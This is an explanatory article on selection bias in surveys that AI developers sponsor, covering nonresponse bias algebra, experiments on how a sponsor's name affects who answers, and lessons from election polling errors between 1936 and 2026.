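# Selection bias in AI capability and risk surveys paid for by developers

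## What is selection bias, and which AI surveys do developers pay for?

Selection bias is the error that arises when the people whose answers a survey counts differ, in what the survey measures, from the people it is meant to describe. It matters for artificial intelligence because companies that build AI systems now pay for surveys that ask their own employees, their customers, the general public and outside scientists what AI can do, how fast it will improve and what dangers it poses. Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) noted in *Surveys Considered Harmful?* that AI companies draw on surveys for their policies and that US government strategy papers on AI often cite survey results.

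In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, polled 1,334 of its staff, while the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults. NDTV reported that 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of the public. The 39% is an estimate for all US adults, while the 91% covers only the Anthropic employees who answered. Applying the 91% to all Anthropic employees requires a further assumption, and applying it to AI experts in general requires a much stronger one. In the passage of its report that NDTV quotes, Anthropic presents the staff poll as evidence of how "people closest to the technology anticipate its future". But many such people work for competitors or universities, and someone who expects AI to stall has less reason to take a job at Anthropic.

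### The terms

The *target population* is the people a pollster wants to describe. The *sampling frame* is the list or panel from which the pollster invites people, and it can differ greatly from the target population. Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview with a version of Claude about their hopes and worries, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. The sampling frame was the list of account holders, so it left out people who refuse to use AI, who may have strong views on it.

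Polls of the general public mostly rely on standing panels. An *opt-in panel* consists of people who signed up to take surveys, usually for rewards. YouGov runs one, and Anthropic (2026) used it for the first wave of its Anthropic Public Record, a survey of 51,993 Americans. A *probability panel* consists of people the pollster recruits at random from a near-complete list, such as postal addresses. The 5,410 adults in Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* came from a probability panel. Random recruitment gives nearly everyone a known chance of being invited, whereas nobody knows how likely a given person was to join an opt-in panel, and most people never join one.

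*Unit nonresponse* occurs when an invited person does not take the survey, and *item nonresponse* occurs when a respondent skips a question or drops out before reaching it. How a pollster treats skipped items can change the results. For example, Anthropic kept people who skipped a question or answered "don't know" in the denominator of its Public Record percentages, which makes every percentage somewhat lower than it would be among people who gave an opinion.

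*Weighting* means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches known population totals. If graduates are 35% of the country and 50% of the sample, each graduate counts as 0.7 of a person. This works for characteristics with census totals, such as age, education and state, but no census records how excited people are about AI. Suppose that among 30-year-old graduates in Ohio, AI enthusiasts are twice as likely as the rest to take an AI survey. Weighting can correct the proportion of such graduates in the sample and still leave too many enthusiasts among them. Statisticians use the term *nonignorable nonresponse* for nonresponse that still depends on the opinion being measured after they adjust for known characteristics.

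"Representative" can mean several things. Of the 44 papers on AI surveys that Tahaei and colleagues reviewed, 14 claimed representative samples, but they did not all use the term in the same sense. A poll is often called "nationally representative" just because its weighted sample matches the country on a few demographic traits.

The *margin of error* is the range expected from random sampling alone. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p say yes, the usual 95% margin is

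1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With n = 2,000 and p = 0.5, the margin of error is 2.2 percentage points, as printed in Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 US adults. The formula leaves out selection bias because it doesn't account for people who refused to take part or were never on the list the sample was drawn from. The margin shrinks as the sample grows, whether or not the bias does.

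### How large is the bias?

A little algebra shows what the bias depends on. Suppose a company invites its whole target population and a share r responds. The true population mean is a mixture of the two groups:

true mean = r × (respondents' mean) + (1 − r) × (nonrespondents' mean)

The survey reports only the respondents' mean. Subtract the true mean from it, collect terms, and the result is

bias = (1 − r) × (respondents' mean − nonrespondents' mean)

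or in words, the share not responding times the gap between those who responded and those who did not.

In a hypothetical example, a company emails a survey to a large group of scientists and 15% respond. Of those, 40% answer yes to a question about AI. Of the 85% who did not respond, 25% would have answered yes. The true figure is 0.15 × 40% + 0.85 × 25% = 27.25%, so the 40% the company reports is 12.75 points too high. The identity gives the same error, 0.85 × (40% − 25%) = 12.75 points.

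Inviting more scientists reduces the margin of error but not the bias. If the company invited 10,000 scientists and 1,500 answered, the margin of error around the 40% would be about 2.5 points. If it invited 100,000 and 15,000 answered, the margin would fall to 0.8 points, but the bias would still be 12.75 points. In practice, the company can't calculate the bias because it knows only the response rate and the respondents' answers, not the 25% figure for scientists who didn't respond.

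The identity treats people as fixed responders or fixed nonresponders, which is too crude. Someone who deletes the first email may answer the reminder. A more general version gives each person a *response propensity* p, the probability that this person answers if invited. Let y be the person's answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no. In a large survey the respondents' mean is then approximately the average of p × y across the population, divided by the average of p. Subtracting the true mean leaves

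bias ≈ Cov(p, y) ÷ (average p)

where Cov(p, y), the covariance, is the average of p × y minus the product of the two averages. It is positive when people who would say yes are also likelier to respond.

In the same invented survey, 27.25 of every 100 scientists would say yes, and 6 of those respond, a propensity of 22%. The other 72.75 would say no, and 9 of those respond, a propensity of about 12%. The covariance is 0.06 − 0.15 × 0.2725 = 0.019125, and dividing by 0.15 gives 0.1275 again. A difference of about ten points in willingness to respond, which nobody inside the company would notice, raises the measured share of yes answers from roughly a quarter to two-fifths.

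Low response by itself does no such damage. If every scientist has the same 5% chance of responding, whatever they think, the covariance is zero and so is the bias. A survey with 70% response and a 15-point gap between respondents and nonrespondents is off by 4.5 points; one with 5% response and a one-point gap is off by less than one. A low rate does leave more room for trouble, since the covariance is divided by a smaller number. But a critic who points only to the response rate has not shown that a survey is biased, and a sponsor who boasts of a high one has not shown that it is sound. (The data defect correlation, on which some analysts of political polls rely, is a rescaled version of the same covariance.)

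In AI surveys, use of the technology is an obvious candidate for what links people's willingness to respond with their opinions. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, 56% of Americans who regularly use AI at work expected it to manage at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030, against 28% of those who had never tried it. If a population were split evenly between these two groups, the true figure would be 42%. A survey that reached only the users would report 56%, and adding more users would not lower it.

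### Where selection happens

A sponsor's stake in the result can bias a survey only by influencing some decision. Selection bias can enter through who is invited, who answers, and what the sponsor releases.

Choosing whom to invite can bias a survey before anyone sees a question. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied scientists enrolled in OpenAI's ChatGPT for Academic Researchers programme and report that 98% of survey respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. The newspaper Al Bayan (2026) reported that the survey had 251 respondents and relayed outside researchers' caution that participants had chosen to join the programme, which scientists interested in AI are more likely to do. The identity applies here too, with "not in the frame" in place of "not responding". If the target population is all scientists, the share outside the frame is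 very large, and 98% could be accurate for scientists in the programme but too high for the profession.

Who answers a survey depends partly on what the invitation offers. For Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists, whom they recruited by email for a study that offered access to Claude Max, a paid subscription. Researchers with no interest in AI had little reason to reply, and the authors expect respondents to be heavier users and more optimistic than nonrespondents. The respondents were fairly similar to an earlier sample that had received a more generic invitation, which is some reassurance, though people who answer a generic email are volunteers too. Only 20% of respondents regularly used coding agents, tools that write and run analysis code on their own, and the true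 share was probably even lower if enthusiasts were overrepresented.

Release is the hardest point for outsiders to observe. *Selective publication* means releasing some results and withholding or delaying others because of what they show. It can mislead even when every survey is sound. If a company runs ten careful polls and publishes only the four it likes best, the overall picture is distorted even though each published result is accurate. Releasing results piecemeal doesn't prove selective publication, since researchers often split a large survey between publications. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, from September 2026, contains economic expectations from an August survey of 10,980 Americans, apparently the same survey that supplied the 39% for the separate report on Nobel-level discoveries. Showing that a company withheld or delayed results because of what they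 show requires some knowledge of the unpublished results.

All three differ from a *response effect*, which is a change in what people answer rather than in who answers. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of Claude, reaching them through internal channels and direct outreach. The first item in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, which appears to be the questionnaire for that study, is the respondent's name. An engineer who would have taken part anyway might describe the company's product more favorably when named, though there is no direct evidence that anyone did. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If flattery raises the respondents' yes answers in the invented survey from 40% to 44%, the total error becomes 16.75 points, of which 12.75 come from selection and 4 from the response effect. Getting answers from every nonrespondent would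 remove the 12.75 points but not the flattery, and the new respondents might well flatter too.

### Who runs the surveys

Developers can run a survey themselves, pay a polling firm to run it, or write it up jointly with outside researchers.

A company that runs a survey in-house controls the list of people invited, the questions, the data and the publication date. Companies run staff polls and most user surveys this way. In April, Anthropic (2026) launched the Anthropic Economic Index Survey, which goes to Claude users and links their answers to their usage data. It drew about 9,700 responses, according to The New Indian Express' *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most of their work within a year*. Anthropic also used its own interviewing tool on 1,250 outside professionals in 2025.

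When a developer hires a polling firm, the firm supplies the panel and does the fieldwork, so the developer no longer chooses individual respondents. It may still choose nearly everything else. For example, Anthropic says that two members of its project team, Szymon Sacher and Tess Cotter, "designed and fielded" the August 2026 public surveys with Morning Consult. Readers can therefore infer something about the sample from the pollster's name, but little about who chose the questions or decided which answers to publish.

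Co-authorship arrangements vary widely. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) is a joint study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Of its 18 authors, 15 list an affiliation with Google or Google DeepMind, including all three co-leads. The study draws partly on a survey of 637 US and UK researchers, a count given in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026). Having outside co-authors with their own reputations to protect helps somewhat, but the sponsor is still involved in the research.

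| Who is asked | Sponsor | Fieldwork or partner | Sample size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, on AI's future | Anthropic | In-house | 1,334 | NDTV |
| Staff, on their use of Claude | Anthropic | In-house | 132 | Anthropic |
| Users, on hopes and worries | Anthropic | In-house, Claude as interviewer | 80,508 | Anthropic |
| Users, on their work | Anthropic | In-house | about 9,700 | The New Indian Express |
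| US public aged 16 and over | Anthropic | YouGov | 51,993 | Anthropic |
| US adults, on AI's future | Anthropic | Morning Consult | 10,980 | NDTV |
| Professionals in various fields | Anthropic | In-house interviewing tool | 1,250 | Anthropic |
| Quantitative social scientists | Anthropic | The study's authors, by email | 1,260 | Anthropic |
| US and UK scientists | Google, Google DeepMind | Joint study with MIT FutureTech | 637 | Gamble |
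| Scientists who use ChatGPT | OpenAI | In-house | 251 | Al Bayan |

Anthropic sponsors most of these surveys. This reflects how much the company publishes and is not evidence that its surveys are worse than those of a competitor that keeps its results private.

Sponsors other than developers also have a stake in survey results. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and its poll of 2,000 adults, run by Bryson Gillette in the autumn of 2025, asked Americans how AI development should be governed. Public alarm about AI would help its campaign. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, has a weaker stake in its survey of 349 technical workers, which asked between February and April 2026 how much more value they create with AI (METR, 2026). METR sells no model, but large reported gains would make its work seem more urgent. Funders worried about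 AI risk have a similar interest in the surveys they support.

A sponsor's preferred answer is also not always clear. A developer might want the public to think AI is powerful, or safe, or dangerous enough to justify rules the developer already favours. In the Public Record survey, which Anthropic paid for, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. That result is unflattering to Anthropic, but the company published it alongside its own proposals for mandatory safety testing and government power to block dangerous systems, which a distrustful public might well support.

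## Does the sponsor's name change who answers?

A survey invitation usually names the organisation behind it, and what people think of that organisation can affect whether they answer. Survey methodologists have tested this by sending the same questionnaire under different names. In some experiments the name or the stated topic changed who took part, and in others it made almost no difference.

Groves, Singer and Corning set out the usual explanation in *Leverage-Saliency Theory of Survey Participation* (2000). They argue that people differ in how much they care about each feature of a request, such as its topic, sponsor, payment and the time it takes. *Leverage* is how strongly a feature encourages or discourages a particular person from taking part. *Salience* is how prominent the feature is in the invitation. According to the National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys*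 (2013), the same feature can have positive leverage for one person and negative leverage for another, and people may decide based on only a few features.

In a simple version of the theory, a person takes part if the features' leverages, each multiplied by its salience, add up to more than zero. Imagine that an AI company invites an admirer, a critic and someone who has never heard of it. For all three, the payment has a leverage of +2 and the time required has a leverage of −1. The company's name has a leverage of +3 for the admirer, −3 for the critic and 0 for the stranger. If every feature has a salience of 1, the totals are 4, −2 and 1, so only the critic declines. If the company moves its name into the small print, with a salience of 0.2, the critic's total rises to 0.4 and the critic takes part. The critic would also take part if the company instead raised the payment enough to give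 it a leverage of +5. Nobody can measure leverage this precisely, but the arithmetic shows why a name should matter less when it is inconspicuous or when people have some other good reason to answer.

### A charity and a university

Groves and colleagues tested the effect of a sponsor's name in *Support for the Survey Sponsor and Nonresponse Bias* (2012). They mailed a questionnaire with letters that named either the March of Dimes, an American charity for mothers and babies, or the University of Michigan as the sponsor. They already knew how much each recipient supported the charity, so they could compare respondents with nonrespondents, which an ordinary pollster can't do.

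More people responded when the survey letter named a university as the sponsor than when it named a charity. The charity's supporters were more likely than other people to respond, so both versions of the survey overrepresented them and gave biased results on questions related to support for the charity. The bias was larger when the letter named the charity.

The results so far fit the theory, but support raised participation to the same extent under both sponsors. That doesn't fit a simple version of the theory, in which the charity's name attracts supporters and support therefore matters more when the name is on the letter.

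A possible reason is that people who support charities tend to answer surveys in general. *Nonresponse Bias* (National Research Council, 2013), a chapter of the same book, describes research by Abraham and colleagues on Americans who volunteer. Volunteers responded to surveys at higher rates than other people, even within the same demographic groups, so ordinary weighting could not remove the bias. Supporters may also have found the questions more interesting, whoever was asking, since recipients of a mailed questionnaire can read it before deciding whether to answer.

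The bias could differ even if support had the same effect on participation under both names, because the covariance between support and participation is divided by the average response rate. The same covariance therefore produces a larger bias when fewer people respond. For example, say half the people on a mailing list are supporters. Under a university's name, 40% of supporters and 20% of the others respond, so supporters make up two-thirds of the sample. Under the charity's name, the rates are 30% and 10%, so supporters make up three-quarters. The gap in response rates is 20 points both times, but the error in the share of supporters grows from about 17 points to 25.

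These numbers are invented, and the mechanism probably doesn't fully explain the bias. Groves and colleagues found that the strength of the link between support for the sponsor and nonresponse poorly predicted the size of the bias. They concluded that a model of nonresponse needs to include several characteristics of the people invited, not only their support.

### Interest in the topic

A sponsor's name often reveals a survey's topic. Someone who gets a questionnaire from OpenAI will guess that it is about AI, and may respond because of the topic without caring about the company. Groves, Presser and Dipko studied this in *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* (2004), using four lists of people likely to be interested in particular topics. Across the four lists, the odds of cooperating were about 40% higher when the topic was likely to interest the person. The odds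 are the share who cooperate divided by the share who don't, so this increase would raise a cooperation rate from 50% to 58%, or from 15% to about 20%. The effect was large for three of the groups and absent for the fourth, contributors to fringe political candidates.

An effect of that size need not bias a survey much. Suppose half of a population is interested in AI, and 60% of the interested half and 40% of the other half would answer yes to a question. The true figure is 50%, but with response rates of 20% and 15%, the survey would report 51.4%. Even if the interested half responded at four times the rate of the other half, the error would be only 6 points. Interest alone can cause a large error only if the two groups differ widely in both their answers and their willingness to respond. Their answers might differ that widely on some questions about AI, particularly on how much people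 use it.

Groves and other colleagues tried to produce this kind of bias deliberately in experiments published in 2006. They succeeded in changing response rates in one of three attempts, a mail survey of American Birding Association members, World Wildlife Fund contributors and the general public. Some recipients got a questionnaire described as being about birds and bird-watching, and others got one about the design of indoor shopping malls. The birding association's members responded to the bird survey at much higher rates than the other two groups. Among the wildlife contributors who responded, those with the bird version were much more likely to report having watched birds in the past year. Enclosing two dollars weakened the link between interest in birds and responding, as the theory predicts, because the money gave people with no interest in birds a reason to reply.

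### Web panels

The results on topic interest may not carry over to standing panels, whose members have already agreed to take surveys. Keusch's *The role of topic interest and topic salience* cites a survey in which 92% of 2,000 German respondents called an interesting topic an important or very important reason for taking part. But people don't always know why they do things, and these respondents had all agreed to answer a survey.

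*The Presentation of a Web Survey, Nonresponse and Measurement Error* (Tourangeau, Groves and colleagues, 2009) describes a 2007 experiment that offers better evidence. The researchers first surveyed 3,000 members of two opt-in panels about their attitudes and lifestyles, in the name of the University of Michigan. Respondents gave their views on gun control and rated twelve organisations, three of which the researchers had made up. About a month later, the researchers invited the same people to what looked like an unrelated survey, naming one of the three invented organisations, chosen at random, as its sponsor. They could then use the earlier answers to see what kind of person responded to each name.

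| Sponsor in the invitation | Completed the second survey | Of these, gun in household | Of these, favoured gun control over gun rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Coalition of Gun Owners | 66.0% | 36% | 60% |
| National Center for the Study of Crime | 68.0% | 35% | 61% |
| National Coalition for Victims of Gun Violence | 68.2% | 34% | 59% |

The three groups of respondents were nearly identical. The researchers also compared respondents with nonrespondents on six measures, for the whole sample and within each version of the invitation. After they adjusted for age, race and education, four of these differences were statistically significant, compared with about 2.7 expected by chance alone.

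Other things did affect participation. Members of five or more panels had nearly twice the odds of completing the second survey, after adjustment for other factors. Members of the panel that credited $3.50 for each survey also had nearly twice the odds, compared with members of the panel that offered a sweepstakes. These people apparently decided as regular survey-takers and gave little weight to the name in the invitation.

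Despite this result, a sponsor's name could still affect who responds in a panel. People who liked the assigned sponsor better, relative to the other organisations they had rated, were slightly more likely to respond. This effect was not statistically significant, but the published estimate and its standard error are still compatible with a rise in completion from 67% to about 72% for each standard deviation increase in liking.

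There are other reasons for caution. The researchers had invited 47,078 panel members to the first survey to get their 3,000, so people who often ignore surveys were mostly gone before the experiment began. The panel companies sent the invitations, as is customary, not the supposed sponsors. The three organisations were fictitious, so nobody had any history with them. A company whose product people use every day, or blame for a lost job, could provoke a stronger reaction.

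Findings on response rates alone are also mixed. Older studies cited by Tourangeau and colleagues found that people respond more readily to government agencies than to other sponsors. For online questionnaires, the 2023 review *Methods to increase response to postal and electronic questionnaires* combined two trials of university sponsorship with 3,845 participants. The odds of responding were 16% lower with a university sponsor, but the uncertainty range just included no difference. Two smaller trials compared a university logo on every page with only a mention of the university in the information sheet. They found no clear effect, but with only 658 participants they could have missed a sizeable one. None of these figures measures whether the sponsor changed the mix of people who responded.

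### What people answer once they take part

A sponsor's name can also change how people answer, and an ordinary survey can't distinguish this response effect from selection. Even in the bird-watching experiment, some of the extra bird-watching that people reported may have come from better memories rather than from a different set of respondents. The bird questionnaire had a large picture of a bird on its cover, and Tourangeau and colleagues note that it probably reminded people of bird-related activities they would otherwise have forgotten.

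The gun experiment better separates the sponsor's effect on answers from its effect on who responds, because the same people answered some of the same questions twice. When the gun owners were named as sponsor, respondents who had rated that group lowest changed an average of 1.11 answers in a pro-gun direction, while those who had rated it highest changed 1.50. When the neutral crime centre was named, the averages were 1.30 and 1.40. Tourangeau and colleagues think that sympathetic respondents were trying to help the sponsor. In this experiment, the sponsor's name had a small effect on the answers and almost none on who responded.

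Dislike of the sponsor may affect the quality of answers. People who disliked their assigned sponsor were more likely to give the same answer to every item in a grid of questions, a common sign of carelessness. If critics of an AI company do the same, its survey may include them but measure their opinions badly. However, how much people liked the sponsor had no consistent effect on the other signs of carelessness the researchers measured.

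A sponsor's name can also change how people understand a question. Galesic and Tourangeau (2007) asked people about a list of workplace incidents, telling some that the sponsor was Women Against Sexual Harassment and others that it was the neutrally named Work Environment Institute. The first group rated every incident as more likely to be harassment, even a colleague's failure to share information. Terms such as "AI risk" or "safe" are vague enough that a sponsor's name could affect how people read them too. A respondent might take "risk" to mean a faulty answer if the sponsor is a software company, but human extinction if it is a campaign group.

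### When the sponsor is an AI company

None of these experiments used an AI company's name, so they apply to AI surveys only by analogy. The closest match to the gun experiment is a poll of an opt-in panel such as YouGov's, whose members are used to surveys and expect a reward. The sponsor's name probably has little effect on who responds to such a poll. The charity experiment is a better guide when a developer writes directly to people who already have some relationship with it. For example, when Anthropic invited Claude.ai account holders to an interview with Claude, the sponsor was obvious.

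The analogy with a charity is imperfect because the March of Dimes has supporters and many people who are indifferent to it, but few enemies, whereas AI companies have plenty of critics. In Anthropic's own poll, only 15% of Americans trusted such companies to make decisions about AI. Some critics will refuse to help a company they distrust, while others will welcome the chance to tell it what they think. Leverage-salience theory allows for both reactions and can't predict which will be more common.

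The invented figures below show how much this matters. Fans of the company are 30% of the population, critics 20% and indifferent people 50%. When asked whether AI will do more good than harm, 80% of fans, 10% of critics and 40% of the indifferent say yes. When asked whether AI will soon be able to do most office work, 80% of fans, 80% of critics and 30% of the indifferent say yes. The critics' figure is high here since people who fear AI may do so because they think it is powerful. Indifferent people always have a 10% response rate.

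| Reaction to the company's name | Fans responding | Critics responding | Overall response | Yes to "more good than harm" | Yes to "most office work" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10.0% | 46% (true figure) | 55% (true figure) |
| Attracts fans, repels critics | 15% | 5% | 10.5% | 54% | 56% |
| Attracts critics only | 10% | 20% | 12.0% | 40% | 59% |
| Attracts both | 15% | 17% | 12.9% | 46% | 61% |

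If the company's name discourages critics from responding, the survey overstates approval of AI by 8 points. If critics are eager to complain, it understates approval by 6 points. If the name attracts both supporters and critics, the errors cancel and the approval figure is right. But the figure for what people expect AI to do is then 6 points too high, because indifferent people, who have the most modest expectations, are underrepresented.

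The overall response rate is a poor guide to whether the sponsor's name changes who answers. In the second row, it rises by only half a point while the first answer moves by eight. A company that tested its invitation with and without its name and compared only response rates would conclude that the name was harmless.

Employees can also react in opposite ways when their employer sponsors the survey. Loyal employees may answer out of duty, while dissatisfied ones may keep quiet for fear that a manager will identify them. But dissatisfied employees may also have the strongest reason to respond, because only their employer could fix the problem. Their contented colleagues may simply ignore the email.

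A survey paid for by an AI company therefore doesn't necessarily overrepresent people who like AI companies. That may well be the more common case, particularly among a company's own customers, but the claim needs evidence for each survey and sometimes for each question. The best evidence would come from randomising the sponsor's name, as the experiments above did, and comparing both answers and response rates.

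### Hiding the sponsor until the end

A pollster can avoid the problem by naming the sponsor only after the last question. The name then can't affect who starts the survey or how they answer. This works only if nothing else reveals the sponsor. A long series of questions about Claude would lead many respondents to suspect Anthropic, and some might drop out partway through.

Hiding the sponsor's name leaves other sources of selection bias in place. If the invitation mentions AI, people interested in the subject may be more likely to accept. A vaguer invitation, like those used in some surveys of researchers, would help, but people who find the subject boring or upsetting can still leave once the questions begin. If people who are comfortable with technology are more likely to join online panels, they will be overrepresented whether or not the sponsor is named. The sponsor can also still choose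 which population to survey and which results to publish.

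## What have political pollsters learned about people who do not answer?

Election polls are among the few surveys that can be checked against the truth, because officials count the votes soon after the last interview. If polls miss in the same direction in many states, the people who answered may well have differed from the people who voted. Such misses can also happen because respondents change their minds, hide their choice or fail to vote. Much of what pollsters know about nonresponse comes from ruling out those other causes.

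### Ten million ballots

The *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, used large postal polls to correctly predict the winner of every presidential election from 1916 to 1932. In 1936 it polled ten million people, and more than two million replied. Alfred Landon, the Republican, received 1,293,669 votes in the poll and Franklin Roosevelt received 972,897, according to the count reproduced on the teaching website History Matters. The magazine predicted that Landon would win with 57% of the vote. Roosevelt won with 60.8%, according to Random Services' *The Literary Digest Poll*.

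The prevailing explanation for the poll's failure, which Lusinchi examines in *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, is a biased sampling frame. The magazine took most of its names from telephone directories and car registration lists, and people who owned telephones and cars in 1936 were mostly well-off and inclined to vote Republican. But as Lohr and Brick (2017) note in *Roosevelt Predicted to Win*, the response rate was only 24%, so nonresponse could have biased the result as much as the frame did.

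In 1988, the political scientist Peverill Squire used a 1937 Gallup survey, which had asked people whether they took part in the *Digest* poll, to separate the bias in the mailing list from the bias in who replied. He concluded that the poll had both. If everyone on the list had replied, the poll would still have been inaccurate, but it would have shown Roosevelt ahead.

The magazine could have noticed the problem before the election, because it had asked people how they voted in 1932. Lohr and Brick found that weighting the replies by that earlier vote would have predicted an Electoral College majority for Roosevelt. This weighting doesn't require knowing whether the missing Democrats never received a ballot or threw it away.

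More replies would not have helped the *Literary Digest*. George Gallup, who was just starting his polling firm, correctly predicted Roosevelt's win from a sample of 50,000. DePaul University's *Forecasting the 1936 Presidential Election* recounts that he also predicted the magazine's result. From only 3,000 people, he estimated that the magazine would put Roosevelt at 44%, and its 2.4 million replies put Roosevelt at 43%.

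The *Digest*'s 24% response rate would be high for a poll today. Josh Clinton, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, told the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, that pollsters are lucky to get 5% or 6% by telephone. Yet modern polls usually come much closer to the result than the *Digest* did. In *The Impact of Nonresponse Rates on Nonresponse Bias* (2008), Groves and Peytcheva looked well beyond elections, pooling 59 studies that had some information about nonrespondents. There, too, a survey's response rate was a poor predictor of its bias, and the bias often varied more between questions within one survey than between surveys.

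### Swings in who answers

Nonresponse can also make opinion appear to change when it hasn't. In mid-September 2012, Barack Obama led Mitt Romney by about four points in the polling average. After their first debate, on 3 October, Romney led in nine of the next twelve polls, and commentators concluded that Obama had lost votes because he performed poorly. Gelman, Goel and colleagues (2016) argue in *The Mythical Swing Voter* that most of the swing came from a change in who took the polls.

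Pollsters' first clue came from Pew Research Center's 2012 surveys. Obama led Mitt Romney 51–42 among registered voters in September, but the two were tied 46–46 just after their first debate. Over the same three weeks, the share of respondents who recalled voting for Obama in 2008 fell from 47% to 42%, while the share who recalled voting for the Republican, John McCain, rose from 32% to 37%. Votes cast in 2008 could not have changed, so the second survey may have reached a smaller share of Obama's voters. Disappointed Democrats could also have preferred to forget voting for him, and the surveys can't rule that out because each interviewed different people.

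Gelman and colleagues therefore turned to a panel, which let them follow the same people over time. They had offered daily surveys to users of the Xbox gaming console, and 83,283 people had answered at least once before the debate. These people had given their party, ideology and 2008 vote when they registered. The sample was very unlike the electorate, as 93% were male and two-thirds were under 30. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, race, education and state, the sample showed the same sharp fall in Obama's support as the media polls. When they also adjusted for party, ideology and 2008 vote, most of the fall disappeared.

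For two weeks after the debate, Democrats were less willing than Republicans to take the survey, even among people of the same age, sex, race, education and state. A modest drop in willingness can look like a large swing in support. Suppose half the electorate are Democrats, 95% of whom support Obama, and half are Republicans, 5% of whom do. If the Democrats' response rate falls from 10% to 8% while the Republicans' stays at 10%, Obama's measured support drops from 50% to 45%, and a tie becomes a ten-point deficit even though no voter has switched sides.

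### The post-mortems from 2016 to 2026

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, appointed a task force to review the polls for each of the last three presidential elections. Pasek, Mercer and colleagues (2025) recalculated the errors for earlier years by the same method in *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling*, and Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) covers the November midterms. The table gives the average error in the margin between the two parties, which is about twice the error in either party's share.

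| Election | National polls | State polls | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, president | 3.0 points too Republican | 1.9 too Republican | Pasek and colleagues |
| 2016, president | 1.0 too Democratic | 3.3 too Democratic | Pasek and colleagues |
| 2020, president | 3.7 too Democratic | 4.0 too Democratic | Pasek and colleagues |
| 2024, president | 2.5 too Democratic | 2.6 too Democratic | Pasek and colleagues |
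| 2026, Congress and governors | 4.7 too Republican | about 4 too Republican | Pew Research Center |

In 2016 the national polls were good, but polls in several decisive states underestimated Donald Trump's support. One suspected reason was that many state pollsters had not weighted by education. Educated people are more willing to answer polls, and that year they also leaned towards Hillary Clinton. By 2020, 92% of the state polls that disclosed their weighting adjusted for education (Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues, 2022, *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling*), but the polling error was still larger than in 2016.

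The 2020 task force, which Josh Clinton chaired, ruled out several explanations for the polling error. Few voters were undecided late in the campaign, and those who decided in the last week split evenly. Trump's supporters were apparently not lying to interviewers, since the polls missed by more in races where Trump was not a candidate. Biden and Trump supporters who said they would vote were equally likely to do so. The task force concluded that unit nonresponse caused at least some of the error, but it could not establish how much or of what kind because it did not know how nonrespondents had voted.

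One of the task force's hypotheses is that Trump's most loyal supporters may have refused to answer as a political act, because he had told them that polls were fake. The Republicans who did respond would then be unusually willing to vote for Democrats, and a sample with the right number of Republicans would still overstate Biden's support. Consistent with this, the task force found that the polls matched the 2020 result only when Trump was given a much larger 2016 lead among past voters than he had really had. A wrong assumption about which 2016 voters turned out again could have produced the same pattern.

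*Reluctant Republicans?* (Clinton, Lapinski and Trussler, 2022) examined telephone polls in 12 states. The polls drew their samples from voter registration lists, which hold information on people who hang up as well as on people who talk. Democrats were 3 percentage points more likely than Republicans to cooperate, and 6 points more likely than independents, even after the researchers adjusted for age, race, place and several other characteristics. If 23% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans cooperate, an evenly divided electorate produces a sample with a seven-point Democratic lead.

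Correcting for the difference in cooperation reduced the average error in the margin by 4 points, but large errors remained in important swing states. Clinton told the Niskanen Center that the correction did little in Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, where the lists don't reliably show people's party. Differences between people in the same party who did and didn't respond may also have contributed to the remaining errors.

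In the same Niskanen Center programme, Amnon Cavari of Reichman University described research with Guy Freedman on the long decline in response rates. Besides differing by party, people who still answer polls are more educated and more interested in politics. The decline made the parties look more divided than they were on the economy, energy and immigration, and less divided on foreign affairs. It made no difference on civil rights and social welfare.

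By 2024 many pollsters were also weighting by how people had voted in 2020, and that year's state polls of the presidential race had the smallest average error since 1944. To test how much weighting helps, Pasek and colleagues reweighted the raw data from dozens of polls. Unweighted, the samples overstated the Democratic margin by 8.6 points on average. Weighting by demographics removed only about a third of that error, reducing it to 5.5 points, and adding the 2020 vote reduced it to 3.4. The last figure covers fewer polls because some had not recorded the 2020 vote.

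A poll can be accurate overall and still be wrong about smaller groups. In 2024, pollsters who agreed closely on the national race differed by 15 to 20 points on young adults and independents. Some found Kamala Harris 25 points ahead among Hispanic voters, while others found her behind. Weighting by past vote brings a poll's total close to a known result, but it does not guarantee that the respondents in each group are typical of that group.

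In 2026, polls underestimated the Democratic margin by at least 2 points in 21 of the 27 Senate and governor's races that Pew Research Center examined. The errors reached almost 9 points in Texas and Georgia. Many people had expected polls to underestimate Republicans, as they had in three earlier presidential elections. Democrats were more willing than Republicans to take the polls that year, so the errors can't simply have come from too few Democrats answering. Pew considers it too early to name the cause.

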